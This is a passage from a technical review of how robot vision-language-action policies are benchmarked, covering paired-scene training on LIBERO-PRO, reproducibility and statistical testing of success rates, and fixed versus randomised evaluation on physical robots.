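Chen and colleagues varied their data more selectively, to stop a policy from choosing its movement from the instruction alone. They created pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction $\ell$ but different scenes $s$ and $s'$, which require different actions $a$ and $a'$. In LIBERO, they usually made the second scene by mirroring the first, transforming the gripper's path to match and keeping the replays that succeeded. Training puts both halves of a pair into the same update:

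$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(s, \ell, a) + L_\theta(s', \ell, a')\big]$$

$L_\theta$ is the ordinary imitation loss for a network with parameters $\theta$, and the average runs over the pairs. A network that ignores the scene can't fit both halves of a pair, because they have the same instruction but require different movements.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained three versions of π0.5 for the same number of steps, with the same number of samples per update and the language part of the network frozen. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites and three training runs.

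| LIBERO-PRO test | Original data | New scenes added | New scenes, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Reworded instruction | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| New appearance | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| Swapped positions | 36 | 56 | 59 |
| New task | 21 | 30 | 28 |

Success on swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, and the new scenes account for 20 of those 23 percentage points. Using more of the original demonstrations did not have this effect. When Chen and colleagues went from using a quarter of them to using all of them, success on swapped positions and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below ordinary success in every suite.

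One might suspect that the mirrored scenes happened to resemble the test. To check, the researchers measured how far each swapped test layout $c$ lay from the nearest training layout of the same task:

$$d(c) = \min_{c' \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n} \lVert x_o(c) - x_o(c') \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of training layouts, $n$ is the number of objects and fixtures, and $x_o$ is the position of object or fixture $o$ on the table. No swapped layout came closer than 6.4 centimetres per object to an added layout. In every suite, the typical swapped layout was farther from the added layouts than from the original ones. The gain therefore didn't come from near-copies of the test scenes, although individual objects may still have been in familiar places.

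The policy learned only the distinctions that its new data required. When the instruction in LIBERO-Spatial named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original task in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained version did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object, both versions usually still picked up the black bowl, because mirroring the table had not added any other object to move in that suite.

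A test on a physical UR5e arm separated the effect of variety from that of quantity more cleanly. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations of picking up one of four objects and putting it in a box. The standard policy saw all 400 in one layout, while the other two saw 100 in each of four mirrored layouts. When the objects and box were in positions not used in training, the standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The four-layout policy succeeded in 30, or in 35 with paired training. Chance could explain the difference between 30 and 35, but not the one between 3 and 30. On the original layout, both four-layout policies did nearly as well as the standard one, with 37 successes each compared with 40.

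Pairing made a larger difference on CALVIN, whose demonstrations already include the same instructions on different desks. Training on matched pairs of these demonstrations raised the rate of completing all five tasks from 58% to 76%, without any new data. Each version was trained only once.

### Why front-back mirroring failed

In their first attempt to train the policy on LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. When they mirrored the scenes left to right instead, success was 93%.

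Both kinds of mirroring change the required movement. The researchers attribute the difference to the camera image, because the most prominent objects still appear in similar parts of it after a front-back mirror. The policy then receives the same instruction for two scenes it can barely tell apart, each requiring a different movement. If it couldn't distinguish them at all, it could at best choose between the movements at random and succeed about half as often as before, or 47% of the time. The actual success rate was even lower, perhaps because the policy plans only a short stretch of movement at a time and can switch between movements partway.

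When the researchers also shifted the mirrored objects to a different part of the image, ordinary success rose to 97%. This supports their explanation, although they didn't directly test whether the policy was confusing the scenes. Useful variation has to change which action is correct, and the camera images have to show which action that is. The same applies to tests. If two test scenes look alike to the robot's cameras but need different actions, a policy may fail one of them for lack of information. This may be the case with SimplerEnv's raised blocks, which are viewed by a single fixed camera.

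Variation that the policy can see isn't enough either. In these trials on LIBERO-Object alone, success with swapped positions never rose above 12%. Chen and colleagues achieved the much larger gains later, when they trained on all four suites together.

### What maintainers can do about it

Maintainers could hide the test conditions, but a secret seed wouldn't have affected RageVLA, because its makers used none of LIBERO-PRO's layouts. Hiding the range of changes as well would make targeted training harder, at least until developers learned from repeated submissions which changes lower the score. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Because LIBERO-PRO's code was public, outsiders were able to discover that it gave policies the wrong instructions.

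A benchmark can also hold back a whole kind of change. RageVLA's result on new appearances and the retrained π0.5's trouble with new object names show how much this can reveal. This works only until developers train on that kind of change, and a failure on a held-out change may again reflect weak generalisation rather than a shortcut.

Combining familiar changes is a cheap way to make new ones. Let $s_{00}$ be a policy's success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates under each of two changes, and $s_{11}$ its rate under both. If the two changes reduced success independently, we would expect

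$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with image noise. If each change reduced success by the same proportion in combination as it does alone, the policy would succeed in about 47% of rollouts with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts per pair, and consistently found success below this kind of prediction, which they call a negative interaction. They tested the policy without its extra training, so their results don't show whether training on single changes would also help with combinations.

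Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require each submission to report how close its data are to the test. For object layouts, the distance that Chen and colleagues calculated would be a reasonable start, but wording, lighting and camera position would each need a separate measure. Developers would also have to know what is in their pretraining data. A strict ban on outside data would penalise collecting varied demonstrations, which is a legitimate way to make a robot more reliable. Separate rankings for restricted and unrestricted data would avoid this.

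Maintainers can also keep producing new tasks, as the RoboLab benchmark does. This makes the test harder to train for, but developers who have the generator can train on its output too. That doesn't necessarily invalidate the test if the generated tasks vary as much as CoinRun's levels do, but each new task could have a faulty instruction or success checker.

LIBERO-X combines graded levels of difficulty with a supplied training set. If every developer uses only that set, differences in score are easier to attribute to the policies, and the levels show where each policy starts to fail. The levels are most useful when they measure a known departure from the training data. LIBERO-Plus also has five levels, but Fei and colleagues based them on how often four existing models succeeded. A variant at the top level is hard for those models but may be easy for a policy trained on the same kind of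 change.

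## How reproducible are randomised results, and what do repeatable comparisons require?

A claim that one policy beats another should hold when the test is repeated. But people who call a result reproducible may mean that the rollouts are identical, that the scores are the same, or that the policies rank in the same order. A laboratory can reproduce the ranking even if the scores change, and can get nearly the same scores even if none of the rollouts match the originals.

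For their own audit, Jiang and colleagues ask that a rerun follow the documented procedure and that its score differ from the original by no more than chance would explain. They don't ask for identical rollouts, because these are hard to get even when every test condition is fixed.

### Where the variation comes from

Randomised scoring adds variation by changing the test conditions. A fixed list of conditions removes that source of variation, but the physics, the rendering and the policy's random choices can still differ between runs.

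Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO using two computers with the same model of graphics card but different processors. The policy, seed, starting state and code were the same. In one LIBERO-Goal rollout, the simulator's state differed slightly between the two computers after the first step. The camera images stayed identical until step 54 and the policy's actions until step 58. At step 88, the task was complete in one run but not in the other. The difference had grown through contact between the bowl and the table as the robot lifted the bowl.

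On different hardware, the simulator's state diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks compared, and in five of them the images and actions diverged too. On CALVIN, changing the processor made no difference in 50 sequences. Changing the graphics card altered rollouts on all four benchmarks tested. Repeats on the same machine were identical, so exact repetition is possible, but a laboratory with different hardware shouldn't expect it. These few comparisons don't show how often hardware changes the final outcome.

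Many VLAs also start each action from random noise. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the effect with GR00T-N1.5 on one RoboCasa task. Each test had 50 rollouts, ten in each of five fixed scenes, with new noise each time. The researchers ran this test ten times. One saved version of the policy scored between 34% and 42%, and a weaker one between 12% and 28%. With 100 attempts per scene, the ranges narrowed to 37.0–39.6% and 19.6–22.6%.

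The researchers conclude that more trials can't eliminate this randomness, although they reduced it about as much as sampling theory predicts. For their main comparisons, they fixed the noise as well as the scenes. This makes a score repeatable on the same machine, but the fixed noise is still a single draw, and another draw might favour a different policy.

A claim about a training method, rather than one trained policy, must also account for randomness in training. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two models from scratch with five seeds each. On LIBERO-Plus, EffVLA scored between 77.2% and 80.0%, and the other model scored between 75.5% and 79.0%. EffVLA led under every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, so the ranking stayed the same even though the scores varied. If the models were equally good, one of them would still lead under all five seeds in one out of 16 such experiments.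 The steady size of the lead is better evidence than the five wins alone.

### How closely reruns match published scores

*vla-eval* (2026) reran six published codebases with fixed seeds and packaged software. The LIBERO scores came within about two points of the published ones, and the SimplerEnv scores were one to eight points lower. On SimplerEnv, DB-CogACT scored 63.5%, six points below its published result. With 24 rollouts on each of four tasks, the gap is about six successes, which could easily be chance.

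In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran five policies on LIBERO and got averages within 1.8 points of the published ones. The top two changed places because the published results showed no measurable difference between them. π0.5 had led OpenVLA-OFT by 96.85% to 96.80%, a gap of one rollout in 2,000. In the rerun, OpenVLA-OFT led by 96.90% to 96.55%.

They also found a discrepancy on LIBERO-Plus that is too large to be due to chance. The published success rate for π0 under image noise is about 79%, but they measured 18.7%. Other groups that tested the public version of π0 got 16% to 20%, and the benchmark's maintainers are checking where the original figure came from. Until they finish, the published figure is not good evidence that π0 is robust to image noise.

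Li, Kang and colleagues treat this as the only material exception, but their OpenVLA results also differ considerably from the published ones. OpenVLA scored 37.5% on reworded instructions, compared with 23.0%, and 42.2% on changed layouts, compared with 28.5%. Each category has more than 1,500 variants, so gaps of about 14 points must come from a difference in the software, the policy or the procedure. The overall order of the five policies was still the same.

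### How far chance can move a score

If a policy has a true success rate $p$ and the evaluator runs $n$ independent rollouts, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate. At a 90% success rate, it is about 3.6 percentage points for 70 rollouts and 1.3 points for 500. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts.

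A common rough interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. It works badly near 0% or 100%, where it can even extend past the limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts succeed, the ends of its 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, satisfy

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

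where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ rollouts. The lower end is the success rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result this poor or worse would be equally rare.

In an example from NVIDIA, which developed RoboLab, a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts has an uncertainty interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 rollouts and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 88.0–91.8%. Scores for single tasks are much less certain because each task usually gets only a few rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten per task, which gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the policy succeeds half the time. The paper recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for claims about individual tasks.

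These intervals assume that the evaluator chose the number of rollouts beforehand. Someone who checks the result after every rollout and stops as soon as one policy is significantly ahead will declare false winners too often. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that allows repeated checking, so an evaluator can stop early without raising the error rate. The test needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than one with a fixed number. Decisions also came sooner when rollouts were scored on partial progress instead of only success or failure.

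### Comparing two policies on the same conditions

Suppose that policy A succeeds on 90% of 500 conditions and policy B on 93%. If each policy had its own random draw, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{500} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The three-point gap is then about 1.7 standard errors. A gap this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time between equally good policies, so it falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

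Now suppose that both policies ran on the same 500 conditions. On 88% of them both succeed, and on 5% both fail. A alone succeeds on 2%, and B alone on 5%. Only the last two groups distinguish the policies. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares on which A alone and B alone succeed, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (b-a)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 + 0.05 - 0.03^2}{500}} \approx 0.012$$

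The gap is still three points, but the standard error has fallen to about 1.2, so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. With separate draws, each policy would need about 1,120 rollouts to reach the same precision.

McNemar's test uses the conditions on which the policies disagree. In this example they disagree on 35, with B winning 25 and A winning 10. If the policies were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time.

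The benefit of matching conditions depends on how often the policies fail on the same ones. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models* compared GR00T-N1.5 with a version that also receives 3D geometry features. Over 600 matched RoboCasa rollouts, the two policies scored 72.2% and 75.2%. The gap is again three points, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.168, which implies that the policies had different outcomes on about 150 rollouts, a quarter of the total. With that much disagreement, a lead of 18 successes could easily be luck. The test also treats the 600 pairs as independent, but they came from running only 40 episodes 15 times each, so the evidence is probably even weaker.

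*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used the same test to work out which parts of a robot system mattered. Its full system clearly beat the basic one, by 28 percentage points over 20 tasks with five seeds each. The gains from several individual parts had wide intervals, and the paper treats them only as supporting evidence.

Policies that use random noise can also share the same noise draws. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) gives each configuration the same starting state, seeds and first noise draw. To get an interval for the difference, it resamples the matched episodes 4,000 times, keeping both results from each episode together, and recalculates the difference each time. Sharing noise is most likely to help when comparing versions of one network, because unrelated networks may turn the same noise into quite different actions.

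Repeatable comparisons require test conditions that match. The same seed can produce different scenes if the generator depends on earlier episodes. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) shows that the same episode number can also correspond to different starting states. When simulated rollouts ran in parallel on LIBERO and some ended early, the next four began from starting states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Islam used scripted stand-ins for policies, so the test doesn't show how many published comparisons this affects, but recording the starting state actually loaded would reveal the problem.

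### How many claimed records are significant

Most papers publish only an average, which doesn't show where the policies disagreed, so it isn't enough for a paired test. Jiang and colleagues therefore examined what could be proved from the averages alone. For each claimed record, they took the new score and the previous best as reported in the same paper, then considered every possible set of individual outcomes that would give those two averages.

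If none of those sets would make the gain significant at the 5% level, the gain is certainly not significant. If all of them would, it certainly is. Otherwise, the published scores are not enough to determine whether the gain is significant.

Suppose the previous best score on a LIBERO suite of ten tasks, with 50 rollouts each, is 97%. Under their formulas, a new score below 97.6% can't be significant, a score of 98.6% or more must be, and the significance of any score between depends on the individual outcomes. The invented policies with 90% and 93% would also fall in the uncertain range if their 500 rollouts were divided among ten tasks, although the paired outcomes give a clear answer.

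Claimed records were provably significant in 19.8% of cases on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to fewer papers reporting results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin. Scores on those benchmarks therefore lie further apart, and larger gaps are easier to prove significant. LIBERO also has little room left above its best scores. The higher shares don't by themselves show that RoboTwin is a better test.

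Many of the remaining four-fifths of LIBERO records might still pass a paired test if the developers released their outcomes. Even a provably significant gain doesn't necessarily mean the method is better, because the paired test doesn't account for random variation in training or for developers who choose the version that scores best on the benchmark. The small probe's LIBERO scores showed that this choice alone can add more than the 1.6 points that would count as proof above.

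### What each sampling design keeps and gives up

How an evaluator chooses test conditions determines what another laboratory can repeat and whether it can compare a new policy with an old one case by case.

| Design | What outsiders can repeat | Comparison with an old result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list chosen by hand | The same conditions | Paired, if the old outcomes are public | May represent no wider range |
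| Frozen sample | The same conditions | Paired, if the old outcomes are public | Developers can tune to the sample |
| Shared seeds | The same conditions, if the software matches | Paired, if the old outcomes are public | A change in the code can change the scenes |
| Fresh draws each time | The same range | Unpaired, unless someone reruns the old policy | Scores vary from draw to draw |
| Hidden draws by an organiser | Nothing until the organiser releases them | Paired, if the organiser reuses the draws | Outsiders can't check for faults |

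A frozen sample is almost as convenient as a hand-picked list. If the maintainers draw it at random and don't filter it afterwards, its score also estimates the success rate over the whole range, and anyone can calculate a confidence interval for that estimate. The estimate is no longer valid once developers tune their policies to the sample.

*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for policies with memory, publishes one starting seed and runs 50 episodes per task, and each episode keeps the same seed across evaluations. Its simulator is deterministic for a given seed, so another group should get the same starting states without downloading them. Saved states are safer in the long run, because a later change to the generator could produce different scenes from the same seed.

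Drawing fresh conditions reduces reproducibility the most. If two laboratories each test the same policy, with a 90% success rate, on their own 500 conditions, their scores will differ by up to about 3.7 percentage points 95% of the time. This is larger than many claimed gains on LIBERO. The laboratories can shrink the difference with more rollouts, but they can't compare results on individual conditions.

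An evaluator who can run both policies avoids most of this problem. They can draw 500 new conditions, run a paired comparison of the policies on them, and publish the conditions afterwards. However, nobody can rerun older policies whose developers never released the trained weights.

An organiser can keep the randomly drawn test conditions secret and still use the same ones for every policy submitted in a round. Secrecy also makes it harder to train on the test. Releasing each set of conditions after it is retired would let outsiders find faults, though only after the set had been used for scoring, and would give them a fixed set to practise on.

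### Many conditions once, or a few conditions many times

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 rollouts can run 1,000 conditions once or 50 conditions 20 times each. Let $q(c)$ be the policy's chance of success from condition $c$. If the evaluator draws $m$ conditions at random and runs each one $r$ times, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{Var}[q(c)]}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[q(c)(1-q(c))\big]}{mr}$$

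The first term comes from some conditions being harder than others, and only more conditions can reduce it. The second comes from luck within a condition and depends on the total number of rollouts. For a fixed total, using a new condition for each rollout therefore gives the most precise estimate of success over the range.

The GR00T-N1.5 experiment shows how repeating the same scenes can make a score look more reliable than it is. With 100 attempts at each of five scenes, the better version's score had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points over ten repetitions. If all 500 rollouts had been independent draws, we would expect about 2.2 points. The likely reason is that the scene largely determined whether an attempt succeeded. The score of just under 40% would fit a policy that nearly always succeeded in two scenes and nearly always failed in the other three. In that case, the standard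 error for its success rate over new scenes would be about 22 points, and repeating the same five scenes would not reduce it.

Repeating a test is more informative when outcomes vary within a condition. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested trained policies on a physical arm, twice on the same ten object placements. In the pairs of tests with at least one success, placements that worked the first time worked again in 39 of 56 cases, and those that failed the first time worked the second time in 23 of 44. Placement made some difference, but much less than the scene seems to have made for GR00T-N1.5.

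The same reasoning applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. For example, a hundred attempts with five new cups give a sample size of five.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran one rollout on each of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 variants. The policy, a version of ABot-M0 trained only on ordinary LIBERO, succeeded in 8,027, or 80.03%. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This understates the uncertainty for new tasks, because all the variants come from the same 40 tasks. It also doesn't correct for how the benchmark's designers filtered the variants by difficulty.

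The large number of variants allows useful comparisons between kinds of change. The policy succeeded in 94.9% of rollouts with new lighting, 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a new starting pose for the arm. Each of these categories had more than 1,100 variants, so chance can't account for the gap between lighting and the other two.

A single rollout per variant doesn't show how reliable the policy is from any one starting point, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that always succeeds on 80% of the variants and always fails on the rest has the same expected score as one that succeeds 80% of the time on every variant. Running each variant twice would distinguish them, because the first policy would get the same outcome both times on every variant and the second on only 68%. For debugging, or for a robot that must do one job reliably, repeating a smaller set of conditions many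 times may be a better use of the available rollouts.

### What another laboratory needs

To repeat a result, a laboratory first needs the exact trained policy, including the weights, the numbers used to scale its inputs and outputs, and any processing between the network and the robot. Li, Kang and colleagues had to leave one policy out of their SimplerEnv reruns because its developers had released the wrong weights and had no corrected version available.

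A laboratory repeating a comparison needs the test conditions as saved starting states, along with the seeds, generator version, exact instruction text, success checker and time limit. Several policies scored lower in Jiang and colleagues' SimplerEnv reruns than in their original papers, partly because the original evaluations allowed more steps. Recording settings can also matter. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, turning on video adds overlays, so a recorded run differs visibly from the one behind the published score.

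Jiang and colleagues also ask for the processor, graphics card, drivers and versions of all the main software. Packaged software like that used by *vla-eval* keeps the software versions the same, but not the hardware. A laboratory with a different graphics card can still make a fair comparison if it runs both policies itself.

The most useful addition to current practice would be a file with the outcome of every rollout, including retries and exclusions. For example, RoboSeed's LIBERO-Plus records contained duplicates for 101 variants, three of which had conflicting outcomes. Ma and colleagues kept the most recent record and reported that the other choices would have put the score between 80.01% and 80.04%. The choice made little difference here, but without a stated rule, a developer could rerun failures and keep the successes.

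With such a file, anyone can recalculate the score, leave out conditions that later prove faulty, and run a paired test against a new policy without rerunning the old one. Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks with fixed test sets to require the file from every submission and to state in advance how large a gain counts as an improvement. For LIBERO-Plus, the file would need only 10,030 lines.

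## How do fixed and randomised tests work on physical robots?

In a simulator, an evaluator can load a saved starting state to give every policy the same scene. In a physical test, someone has to put objects back by hand, and a bowl may end up a centimetre from where it stood before. Daylight also changes, cameras shift slightly and grippers wear. So even a physical test with a fixed list of conditions varies between rollouts, and nobody can exactly recreate the conditions of an earlier one.

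Physical tests are seldom well randomised. People who scatter objects by hand tend to choose places the arm can easily reach and rarely push objects up against each other. The positions have no stated range, so the score doesn't estimate a success rate over any known distribution.

Physical trials are slow, which limits how many conditions a test can cover. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 180 trials of π0.5 in 202 minutes, not counting scoring time. Even at that faster rate, a test as long as LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 variants, would take nearly 190 hours per policy.

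### Putting the scene back

The simplest way to fix an object's starting position is to mark it on the table with tape. This works well for position but less well for angle. The cameras can also see the tape, so if it was there during the demonstrations, a policy could learn to reach for the tape instead of the object.

RoboDojo uses an image overlay instead. The evaluator sees a stored picture of the starting layout laid transparently over the live camera image, and moves the objects until the two match. A frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions relative to each other. The physical part of the benchmark has 18 tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots, and each policy gets ten trials per task. Three people score each trial independently under a double-blind protocol, and their scores are averaged.

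To see how repeatable this is, Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the whole physical test three times with each of three policies. The standard deviation of each policy's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. If only chance varied the outcomes, we would expect about 2.2 points for π0.5 and 1.3 to 1.4 for the other two, based on their published results on each task. The resets therefore added no visible variation, although three rounds are too few to rule out a small amount. Success rates on single tasks varied much more, with a standard deviation of up to 15.3 points, which is what three rounds of ten trials would give if they scored 30%, 50% and 60%.

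Shared sets of objects let different laboratories test with the same bowls and blocks. But *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* points out that lighting, cameras and workspaces are harder to standardise. Central test sites avoid this problem by bringing every policy to the same robots. Competitions such as the Amazon Picking Challenge worked this way. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer site for large-scale testing of VLAs.

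Some sites avoid resetting the task by hand. armnet lets anyone run a publicly available policy for 20 rollouts on a remote pair of arms, which must press a green button and then a yellow one. Sensors in the device record whether the policy succeeded. The buttons spring back by themselves, so the starting conditions barely change, but few household tasks reset themselves this way.

A policy can pass a fixed physical test by relying on a familiar layout, no matter how carefully the evaluator restores the scene. The policy trained in a single layout did this on the UR5e arm. RoboDojo publishes its main test layouts so that others can reproduce the results, and partly guards against this problem by also running official entries on hidden layouts. These can reveal that a developer has tuned a policy to the published layouts, but not that the policy works only within a narrow range of layouts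 if both sets come from that range.

### Varying the conditions fairly

An evaluator can avoid favouring certain object positions by randomly generating a list of positions before the test and following it even when a position is awkward. Using the same list for every policy also allows a paired comparison, though small errors in placing the objects remain.

The order of the trials also matters. Suppose gripper wear lowers every policy's success rate by ten percentage points between morning and afternoon. If policy A runs all morning and policy B all afternoon, B will look ten points worse even if the two are equally good. Shuffling the order spreads the effect of wear across both policies. An operator who doesn't know which policy is running also can't give a favourite easier starting conditions.

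*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) used this approach in 1,800 physical rollouts. The team tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. They pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on single tasks, and compared them with policies trained only on that one task. Each policy had 50 physical rollouts per task in ordinary conditions and another 50 in deliberately changed ones. In simulation it usually had 200.

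On tasks in the pretraining data, the pretrained policies did better overall in both ordinary and changed conditions, on the physical robot and in simulation. Changing the conditions made their advantage much clearer in simulation, where they were significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks in ordinary conditions and 10 of 16 in changed ones. There was no such increase on the physical robot, where they were significantly better in two of three comparisons in ordinary conditions and two of five in changed ones, but there were too few comparisons to tell whether the physical robot really differs from simulation.

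The simulated results are a good argument for testing beyond the training conditions, because an evaluator who used only the ordinary scenes would have found little difference on most tasks. The team chose the changes, so the results don't show that any change would have revealed a difference as well.

### Letting evaluators choose the scene

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had no standard scenes. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot, a single arm on a movable table, but chose their own rooms, objects and instructions. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random without revealing their names. The evaluator set up a scene, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which policy they preferred.

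The conditions only have to match within a pair, so nobody has to recreate a scene in another laboratory or on another day. An earlier benchmark, RB2, also combined results from several laboratories, but researchers had to retrain each policy for every new place and task. RoboArena doesn't require retraining because the policies it tests can already run in unfamiliar rooms.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and predicts

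$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Two policies with equal abilities each win half the time, and a policy whose ability is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The model assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions, which is untrue when evaluators choose their own tasks. The researchers therefore sorted the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks:

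$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big]$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ adjusts for A being unusually good or bad at that group. Each term is the chance that A solves the task and B doesn't. The full version also allows ties. With the default of 60 groups and seven policies, the model must estimate 420 of these adjustments from 612 comparisons. A penalty keeps them small, but a fresh set of comparisons would be a better test of the method.

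After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these rollouts and used that ranking as the reference. The ranking from pairwise comparisons alone agreed with the reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

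The comparison favours the pairs, because they share scenes, tasks and evaluators with the reference ranking, which also includes the paired rollouts. The conventional test had to predict results on tasks that it didn't contain. The result shows that a small sample of varied tasks represents the whole collection better than 17 fixed tasks do, but not that the collection represents the homes or factories where someone might use the robots.

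RoboArena's conditions vary but aren't randomised in the strict sense, because the evaluators chose what to try. Nobody can state the range of conditions or sample from it again. The scenes also differ in many ways at once, so a failure doesn't show whether the camera, the object or the wording caused it. Atreya and colleagues suggest using smaller controlled tests to find the cause.

Preferences also measure something slightly different from success. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, often because both policies got the same score but one moved faster or more decisively. Progress scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the robot finishes its task, and a success rate is better still.

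### More robots and more trials

As policies improve, the differences between them shrink, so it takes more trials to tell them apart. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the company Dyna as saying that, for this reason, "evaluation is the bottleneck." An evaluator needs roughly 1,500 independent trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 95% and 97%. At RoboDojo's pace, that would take one set of robots about 56 hours.

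RoboColosseum, a project that partners with Hugging Face, aims to supply many more trials. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026), the project gives researchers access to more than 100 robots, including humanoids and several kinds of arm, in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every rollout, including failures.

At RoboDojo's pace, 10,000 hours would allow more than 500,000 trials, over 100 times as many as in RoboArena's study. But a policy trained for one kind of arm can't control a humanoid, so each policy would probably run in only some of the 140 environments. The project could still be an excellent randomised test if the organisers draw the environments and object positions at random instead of letting developers pick them. Publishing every rollout would also let outsiders check the scoring.

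### How the mix of tasks decides a ranking

RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks fall into five categories: generalisation (12 tasks), memory (6), long tasks (8), precision (8) and open tasks (8), which require familiar skills but have no demonstrations of their own. The overall score is the mean of the five category scores, so a memory task counts twice as much as a generalisation task.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, briefly led this ranking ahead of policies built specifically for robots. Understanding Robots found in the separate results that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The strongest specialised policies had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

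In the July 2026 scores, a single category could have decided first place. The leading policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.80% of rollouts overall, and no policy exceeded 1.67% on the open tasks. An agent that succeeded in 45% of open tasks and failed everything else would have scored 9% and ranked first. Understanding Robots suggests that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra finds hard might have put another model ahead. But adding them to the precision category would probably have changed little, because that category would still count for one fifth of the overall score, and a new category of precise tasks would have mattered more.

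Astra may also have had more information. RoboDojo's own researchers submitted the Astra entry, and *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) follows that entry's input protocol. The protocol appears to include written notes for four tasks, such as when to keep still during tic-tac-toe. RoboDojo now ranks agents like Astra separately from VLAs, which makes the comparisons fairer, but the task mix still affects the rankings within each list.

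The proportion of fixed to varied scenes can also change a ranking. In the generalisation category, half of the rollouts use standard scenes and half change the background, lighting, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest partial-progress score in standard scenes, at 21.98 out of 100, but came seventh in varied scenes, at 1.57. Spatial Forcing scored 21.25 in standard scenes and 6.98 in varied ones. With the two halves weighted equally, Spatial Forcing leads the category by 14.12 to 11.77. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA would lead only if standard scenes made up more than 88% of the rollouts.

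### Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

A simulator can help choose between policies if it ranks them in the same order as physical tests do, even if the scores differ. SimplerEnv aims for this. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, it replays recorded actions in the simulator and adjusts the arm's stiffness and damping until its path matches the recorded path. It also deals with differences in appearance in two ways.

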